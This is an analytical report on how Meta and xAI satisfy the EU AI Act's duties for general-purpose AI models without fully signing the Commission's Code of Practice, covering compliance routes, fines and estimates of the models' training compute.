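# How Meta and xAI comply with EU rules on general-purpose AI without fully signing the Code of Practice

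## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and who signed the Code

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as credit scoring. A separate chapter puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products like ChatGPT and Gemini. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice (the Code) that these companies can sign to show that they comply. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, signed one of the Code's three chapters.

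Signing the Code is voluntary, but Meta and xAI must still meet the same obligations under the Act as their competitors. Where they have not signed, they need another way to prove that they comply.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A chatbot is one such product, and the model is the trained network inside it. Since generality is hard to measure, the Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

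The duties fall on the "provider": whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU, for money or for free, so a model that a company gives away for download counts as much as one it sells. Nor does it matter where the company sits. The European Commission applies the rules to providers outside the EU as well, which is how two American companies come under them. Such a provider must first appoint a representative in the EU, who holds the model's documentation for the authorities for ten years. If the representative comes to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations, the representative has to resign the mandate and tell the AI Office why. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.)

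A smaller group of models carries "systemic risk", which the Act defines by three conditions. The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it. In practice, the first thing to be checked is computing power. A model is legally presumed to have capabilities this advanced if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for being general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk.

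The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms lawmakers had in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Two layers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes the duties in Article 53. The European Commission's edition of *Article 53* has four of them:

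- **Technical documentation.** The provider keeps an up-to-date record of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hands this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- **Information for downstream developers.** Companies that want to build on the model must get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider can still protect trade secrets.
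- **A copyright policy.** The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular it has to detect and respect opt-outs, since EU law lets companies mine text and data from works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use.
- **A public summary of training content.** This must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

Only the last of these has to be public. People outside the Commission therefore have to judge a provider's compliance with Article 53 mostly from what the company chooses to publish, which limits what they can know about Meta and xAI in particular.

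Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on the provider of any of those models. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, and adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Finally, it must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident means a death or serious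 harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of either list of duties.

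### The Code of Practice

The duties in Article 55 take up only half a page. A provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Act doesn't specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out in July 2025. This leaves both developers and regulators unsure whether a provider has done enough. The Code is meant to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods. A provider outside the Code must instead show what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

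Two of the Code's three chapters are short, with one commitment each, and correspond to Article 53. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes each measure in them. Signatories of the transparency chapter fill in a standard form for each model, covering its architecture, size, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. They keep each form for ten years and answer requests from downstream developers within 14 days.

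The copyright chapter is more specific about conduct. Signatories' web crawlers may not bypass paywalls, must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Signatories also take technical steps to keep their models from producing infringing output and give rights holders a contact point for complaints. Following the chapter does not guarantee that a company has obeyed copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

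The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is far longer. It applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and contains ten commitments:

1. **Framework:** write, apply and update a document on how the company assesses and limits systemic risk.
2. **Risk identification:** work out which systemic risks a model could pose, and write scenarios for each.
3. **Risk analysis:** test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release.
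4. **Risk acceptance:** define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceed only below it.
5. **Safety mitigations:** put in safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft and unauthorised access or release.
7. **Model reports:** give the AI Office a full report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release.
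8. **Responsibility:** decide who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk, and give them resources.
9. **Serious incidents:** track incidents and report them by fixed deadlines.
10. **Records and publication:** keep records for ten years, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where systemic risk calls for it.

The second commitment requires a company to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company can add others.

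The Code is much more detailed than the Act. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", while the Code gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Article 55 also requires "model evaluation". Under the Code, a signatory's report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is available for testing.

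The AI Office receives the framework and the model reports essentially unredacted. The public gets summaries at most.

### Who signed, and who did not

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the French developer Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission lists xAI separately, as it signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed, nor are large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

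Meta decided before xAI. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kaplan said Meta refused because the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes a further argument, that this over-reach will "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them. Some European businesses had made similar complaints, and companies including ASML and Airbus had asked for a two-year delay to the Act.

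The passages that Kroet and Bloomberg Law quote do not identify any particular measure in the Code that goes beyond the Act, but there are some candidates. Article 53 does not explicitly mention preventing infringing output or handling complaints from rights holders, and Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators. These measures can be read as new obligations, or as one way to meet a vague duty that a company is free to meet differently. The Act leaves room for a broad code, since the Code's drafters were to cover "at least" the obligations in the two articles.

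The complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code was published, the EU released a report on how to interpret just one of its ten commitments, the eighth. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the measure on defining responsibilities as the part of that commitment that most needs clarification. But a company that refuses the Code still faces uncertainty, because it is left with only the text of Article 55, which is vaguer.

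xAI took a different line on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. In a post on X, which Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters, the company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter. It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear over-reach. So xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and turned down the two short ones. Its statement also runs the Act and the Code together, as if declining a chapter disposed of the requirement behind it. It does not: xAI still needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

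The Commission did not treat Meta's refusal as a breach. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*, a Commission spokesperson told Politico that the Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and that companies choosing other means risked closer scrutiny from the regulator. According to the Commission's list of signatories, xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means.

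A year later, on 30 July 2026, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta still had not signed the Code and that xAI had still signed only the safety chapter. Two days later, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted a separate EU code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. That code does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

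### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any general-purpose model that a provider places on the EU market from that day on. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, so it could not yet act on its warning to Meta about closer scrutiny.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct problems and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

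Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 111*.

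## What the law requires of a developer that does not sign

Two almost identical paragraphs of the Act set out how a developer that has not signed the Code proves that it meets its duties. Article 53(4) covers the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, and Article 55(2) covers the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

### The routes to compliance

Both paragraphs allow a provider to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, or to comply with the standard once there is one. A provider that does neither must, in the words of Article 53, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define "adequate" or give examples, so the Commission has to decide case by case, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice.

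A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the Commission must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless the Commission can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not give a provider this presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states this explicitly and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

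The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory has to show that it carries out the Code's measures, but not that they are the right ones. Even if a signatory follows the whole safety chapter, the Commission can still find a breach of Article 55 if it concludes that the signatory failed to assess a serious risk. Legally, then, Meta's position is closer to that of a full signatory like OpenAI than one might think from the public argument over signing. Both have to give the Commission evidence, and neither starts with a legal presumption of compliance.

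No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and there is no sign that anyone is drafting one. The standards work under the Act has gone into "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for credit scoring, and it is late. Lawmakers gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to request further standards, but these too are for high-risk systems. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) calls a code of practice a "temporary tool" until standards arrive. If the Commission requested a standard and the standards bodies failed to deliver it, the Commission could write "common specifications" itself.

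A developer can still cite other kinds of technical standards. According to the guidelines, the AI Office may take them into account when it assesses cybersecurity, accountability and governance. They would count as evidence but would not create a presumption of conformity.

Until July 2026, the original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and so give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what this would mean for a company that had not signed. Approval could plausibly have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, in which case Meta's refusal would have achieved very little. Lawmakers removed the power, reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. Under *Article 56*, the Commission may still lay down common rules for all providers if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but the Commission and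 the Board have found this one adequate. Relying on alternative adequate means is therefore more secure now than when Meta chose to do so.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one. This probably doesn't matter, since the recitals (the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose) state that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

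### What the Commission wants from a non-signatory

The Act requires a non-signatory to "demonstrate" compliance but does not specify how. The practical detail comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, published the same day Meta announced its refusal to sign, and from the Commission's questions and answers on signing, which use nearly the same words on this point. Neither document is binding, but both show how the Commission interprets the Act, and a company that ignores them can expect a dispute.

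According to the European Commission's questions and answers, a developer that does not sign the Code will have to report the measures it has implemented to the AI Office. It should also explain how those measures ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

The gap analysis is only a suggestion, because both documents introduce it with "for instance". A developer could instead argue directly from the text of Article 55 without mentioning the Code. That would be risky, because the AI Office's staff would probably compare the developer's measures with the Code anyway, without the developer's explanations.

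Neither document sets a format or a deadline for the report. Signatories, by contrast, have specific deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For non-signatories, the European Commission says only that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they use a code. A non-signatory should therefore report without being asked, but it must decide for itself how early to do so and in how much detail.

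The developer does not have to make any of this public. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply the Act's confidentiality rules to the documents that authorities obtain. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Meta has given the AI Office a long gap analysis or nothing at all.

The Commission also warns non-signatories that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's lifetime. It says this is because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply and will need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. For signatories, the Commission plans to focus on whether they are following the Code.

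Requests for access can be intrusive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what the Commission's testers are doing. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and a deadline. These rules apply to signatories too, but the Commission has written that non-signatories "may" receive more requests.

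Signatories also had an advantage that has now expired. According to the European Commission's general questions and answers on the Code, the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. Non-signatories got no such promise. The difference probably mattered little, since the Commission couldn't fine anyone that year. It could matter if the Commission ever fines a company for an infringement that began in that year, because the length of an infringement affects the size of the fine.

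### How the Code affects fines

Refusing to sign is not itself an infringement. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a formal request for information or documents, or answers it misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
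- withholds access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

The higher of the Act's two ceilings applies, so for any company with a turnover above €500 million it is the 3%.

A non-signatory is more exposed here in two ways. First, under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), it "shall" demonstrate alternative means of compliance. On a literal reading, a developer that does good safety work but never shows it to the Commission has broken the Act. Second, if the Commission sends non-signatories more requests, they run a greater risk of answering one badly.

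When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider commitments that the company made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, but under the guidelines the Commission "may" treat them as a mitigating factor if the company has implemented them. This wording suggests that a company can't expect a lower fine for signing the Code if it then ignores it. Nothing in Article 101 would stop the Commission from counting a broken commitment against a signatory.

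Neither text specifies the size of the reduction, so it is hard to say how much Meta loses by not signing. Not signing does not increase a fine. Meta could also seek a reduction by making commitments under Article 93(3), which Article 101 gives the same weight as commitments in the Code. A provider offers these once the Commission is already looking into a problem, and the Commission can then make them binding.

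Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If Meta and the Commission disagree about whether Meta's means of compliance are "adequate", the Court will make the final decision.

### Signing one chapter

xAI's position is a mixture. In the guidelines, the Commission says that a company opting out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect", which implies that it keeps them for the chapters it did sign. The European Commission's statement on xAI follows the same logic: the company's signature counts for safety and security, and it needs alternative means only for the other two chapters. The table shows how each company has to prove compliance with each group of duties, assuming that it has a model with systemic risk.

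| Duty | Chapter of the Code | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Transparency | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | None | AI Office template | AI Office template |
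| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | Safety and security | Alternative means | The Code |

The Code does not cover the public summary of training content, so Meta and xAI have the same duty to publish one as a full signatory.

The Act does not clearly provide for a signature like xAI's. Article 56(7) allows a provider whose models carry no systemic risk to join only the parts of a code that relate to Article 53, which means leaving out the safety chapter. It doesn't cover xAI's case, because xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, and a court challenge seems unlikely, since the alternative would be for xAI to sign nothing.

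Signing a chapter also does not make it legally binding on the company that signs. The European Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". The Commission could not fine xAI just for skipping a measure in the safety chapter and would have to establish a breach of Article 55. However, the missing measure would be an obvious place to start investigating, and xAI could no longer say that it was complying by a method the Commission had accepted.

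According to the European Commission, there is no deadline for signing the Code, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Meta could still sign one chapter or all three, and xAI could withdraw.

### A worked example: outside evaluators

The Commission has not published a sample gap analysis, so it helps to work through one measure. The Code's rules on testing by independent outsiders are a good example because they are specific and Article 55 contains nothing like them.

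Signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models as part of post-release monitoring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory can do this through an online interface, on its own premises, on dedicated hardware or by releasing the model publicly. It publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and does not train on their inputs and outputs without consent. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against people who test in good faith, and normally lets them publish within 30 business days.

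Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and Article 55(1)(b) requires the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. Neither provision specifies who should do the testing. The Act's recitals mention independent external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing.

Now suppose that a developer tests its model with an in-house team and two paid contractors, who have signed confidentiality agreements. It gives no access to anyone else. For this one measure, a gap analysis that could satisfy Article 55 would need to contain roughly the following:

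1. **The duty behind the measure.** Outside testing serves Article 55(1)(a) and (b), so the developer has to show that its own arrangements achieve what those two points require.
2. **What the developer does.** This means who tested which version of the model, for how long, with what tools, for which risks, and whether the safeguards were on or off. A sentence such as "we work with external experts" would tell the AI Office almost nothing.
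3. **Each difference from the Code.** Here the company chooses and pays the outsiders, they can't publish, nobody outside tests the model after release, and independent researchers have no protection from legal action.
4. **Why the developer still meets the duty despite each difference.**
5. **Evidence.** The AI Office needs something it can check, such as the contractors' complete reports, including the unfavourable parts, and samples of the model's responses.
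6. **A plan for updates.** The Commission wants to hear about modifications throughout a model's life, so an analysis written at launch will go out of date.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth item, where some differences are much easier to defend than others. Paying testers is easy to defend because Article 55 doesn't prohibit it. The developer mainly has to show that it didn't steer the testers, for example by handing over their contracts. The ban on publishing is also defensible as long as the AI Office receives the full results, because Article 55 doesn't require the developer to publish them.

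The lack of outside testing after release is harder to justify. The duty to assess risks extends to the *use* of a model, and users keep getting around safeguards in ways the developer's testers missed. The developer would have to show that it has another way to find these workarounds, such as monitoring misuse and repeating its tests at fixed intervals. It might also compare what its own team found in earlier models with what outsiders later discovered. If outsiders had regularly found serious problems that the team missed, the developer's case for going without outside testing would fail.

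A developer that used no external evaluators would have the most difficulty showing that it complies. The AI Office could argue that leading developers now routinely bring them in, so purely internal testing no longer reflects the state of the art. The developer could answer that "state of the art" in Article 55 describes protocols and tools, and that an in-house team can use the best of both. I find this a reasonable reading of the text, but it doesn't address the underlying worry that a company has an interest in not finding dangers in a model it wants to sell.

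A developer that publishes its model's weights would have less to explain in its gap analysis. Anyone with enough computing power can test the model, and the Code accepts public release as one form of access. The main gap left to explain would be the missing protection for good-faith researchers.

The developer would have to repeat this exercise for every measure that it does differently. Where its practice already matches the Code, a line or two would be enough. A company that works much as the signatories do can therefore stay outside the Code with modest extra work. One with a very different approach has much more to document, with no assurance that the AI Office will accept the result.

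### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

In a literal sense there is something to Meta's complaint that the Code goes "far beyond" the Act. Besides access for outside evaluators, at least three other measures in the safety chapter have no explicit basis in Article 55:

- **Forecasts.** A signatory's framework must estimate when its models will pass the highest level of risk that they have reached so far, and give reasons for the estimate.
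- **Whistleblower protection.** Signatories must protect staff who report problems, and maintain a healthy "risk culture".
- **Public summaries.** Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

The European Commission rejects the complaint. In its questions and answers, it describes the Code as guidance that helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The argument is that Article 55 sets a very general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so any useful guide to it has to mention things that the Act does not.

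That reply is more convincing for some measures than for others. It works for forecasts, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release, and a company can hardly prepare safeguards for a dangerous capability if it has no idea when to expect it. The reply is weaker for whistleblower protection. Employees may be the first to know that a risk assessment is wrong, so protecting them helps, but a company could in principle assess its risks well without giving them special protection. Public summaries are the hardest measure to derive from the Act, because a provider reports to the authorities under Article 55, and they must keep what they receive confidential. The Code's drafters seem to have recognised this, because they limited publication to cases where it helps with systemic risk.

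Meta is right that parts of the Code have no counterpart in the text of the Act. But its phrase "far beyond" seems exaggerated for most of them, since nearly all are recognisable ways of doing what Article 55 requires.

Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code that covers them all could still ask for much more than the Act does, so the official approval of the Code does not settle whether it goes beyond the Act.

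The Commission also defends the Code by saying that it is voluntary. That is legally correct, and a company that thinks a measure excessive can refuse to sign and leave it out, but it then has to explain the omission in its gap analysis. The Code's practical effect therefore depends on which explanations the AI Office will accept. If a developer can write "Article 55 does not require this" next to the measure on public summaries, and the AI Office leaves it at that, the Code adds nothing to the law. But if the AI Office insists on an equivalent for every measure, the Code will bind Meta in practice almost as much as if it had signed.

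## Which Meta and xAI models the systemic-risk duties cover

Article 55 applies model by model, and neither Meta nor xAI has published how much computing power it used to train its current models. The article very likely covers Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, could be above or below the computing threshold, though its capabilities would make it hard to exclude. The largest of Meta's older Llama models is well over the threshold, but Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

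### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high impact capabilities, but its provider can try to rebut that presumption.

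On a literal reading of the Act, a model trained with less computing power could also qualify by the first route if it performs as well as the leading models. But the European Commission writes in its frequently asked questions that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

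Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know before the model passes it, because they allocate computing power before a large training run begins. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total training compute before the run starts and to notify at that point if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep counting for as long as they develop the model, since later training adds to the total. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it.

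A provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the European Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards against systemic risk still carries that risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts them.

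The Commission does not regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed standard, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far below it by 2027. This part of the test could therefore help the owner of an old model.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. If a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model that met the condition, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met it, and the Commission can fine the provider for the failure. If the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the condition, the duties start when it informs the provider. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for this second kind of designation, including how autonomously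 a model can act and what tools it can use. The annex applies even without further rules on these criteria, which the Commission had put low on its list for the year, according to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. As of early December 2026, neither this list nor any decision designating a Meta or xAI model seems to be public. The AI Office must have some working list, though, because it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

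### The arithmetic for the Llama models

Meta used to publish enough about its models for anyone to estimate the computing power behind them. The usual formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter, or weight, in use. During training, working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

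The inputs below come from Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 and its model card for Llama 4.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 0.41 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.22 times |

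For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's paper gives the same total, 3.8 × 10^25, so there is no real doubt that the presumption applies.

Maverick is newer and more capable but took far less computing power to train, because it uses only a small share of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Putting the full 400 billion into the formula would give 5.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations and wrongly place Maverick above the 10^25 threshold.

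The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which offer a check. Meta reports 2.38 million hours of chip time for Maverick. For Behemoth, a larger model in the same family, it reports a speed of about 390 trillion operations per second per chip. If Maverick's training ran at that speed, it used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

Maverick was trained partly by distillation, which means it learned to imitate another model, in this case Behemoth, which Meta never released. Running Behemoth for this purpose also took computing power. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. Its answer does not mention distillation. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, and running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter for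 each token. If Behemoth was run on all 22 trillion tokens, counting that computation would add 1.3 × 10^25 operations and put Maverick over the threshold.

However, Meta says most of this work was part of Behemoth's own training. If only the rest, which is less than half, counts toward Maverick, its total stays below about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Maverick is therefore probably under the threshold, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

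### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

Meta has not published the parameter count or computing power for Muse Spark, but it claims that its new methods reach the same capabilities as Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

The claim is that the new methods can match Maverick with less than a tenth of its computing power, which is less than about 2.2 × 10^23 operations on the figures above. It doesn't follow that Muse Spark's whole training run used so little, or that the model is far below the threshold. Muse Spark is much better than Maverick, so Meta presumably went on training well past that point, but the comparison doesn't show how far. About 45 times 2.2 × 10^23 operations would reach the threshold of 10^25.

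The summary of training data that Meta had to publish helps a little. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 10 trillion of images and video, and more than 10 trillion of audio. If Muse Spark went through 30 trillion tokens once, it would pass the threshold if it used more than about 56 billion parameters per token. If it went through only 10 trillion, the figure would be about 167 billion. Meta describes the model as "small and fast by design", which points to a low number. On the other hand, the token counts are minimums, and the formula leaves out the extra training that teaches a model to reason step by step. Any outside estimate has to assume at least one of the missing numbers, so it can't settle on which side of the line Muse Spark falls. (Meta's own safety framework uses a threshold of 10^26, but that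 has no effect on the Act.)

Even if Muse Spark is below 10^25, its performance makes it a candidate for designation. Kahn reported that at launch it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since called the later Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Meta tells investors that its models match the best in the world, it would be awkward to deny this to the Commission.

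Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October 2026, is larger and so more likely to be over the threshold. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta claims the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, but has not published benchmarks. The model's total training compute is not public either.

### Grok

xAI is just as secretive about its numbers, but the case is easier. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold. That figure rests on assumptions about xAI's hardware and could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion. For Grok 4.5, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives only broad bands, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Still, xAI would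 have had to cut its computing power enormously to get its next flagship below 10^25.

xAI's own conduct points the same way. A company with no systemic-risk models would have had little reason to sign the Code's safety chapter.

The systemic-risk duties may not cover every Grok model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) puts the text data for the company's speech model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, in the range of one billion to 10 trillion tokens. That model could well be under the threshold.

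### Ways to escape or postpone the duties

Models released early have more time to comply with the duties. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model, in July 2024, so the duties take effect for it in August 2027. By then it will be three years old, and Meta would have a good argument that it no longer matches the most advanced models. It may therefore never need a full Article 55 assessment, even though it is the only Meta model whose published training compute is clearly above the systemic-risk threshold.

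The European Commission acknowledges that this transition period may also apply to a "release" today, because the Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, whatever name the company sells it under.

xAI launched Grok 4 just over three weeks before the cut-off of 2 August 2025. Had it built Grok 4.5 from the same run, it might have claimed another year. It doesn't appear to do so, since xAI lists no earlier model on which Grok 4.5 depends and gives 14 July 2026 as its date of release in the EU. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. By the Commission's reasoning the two are one model, and the duties simply continue.

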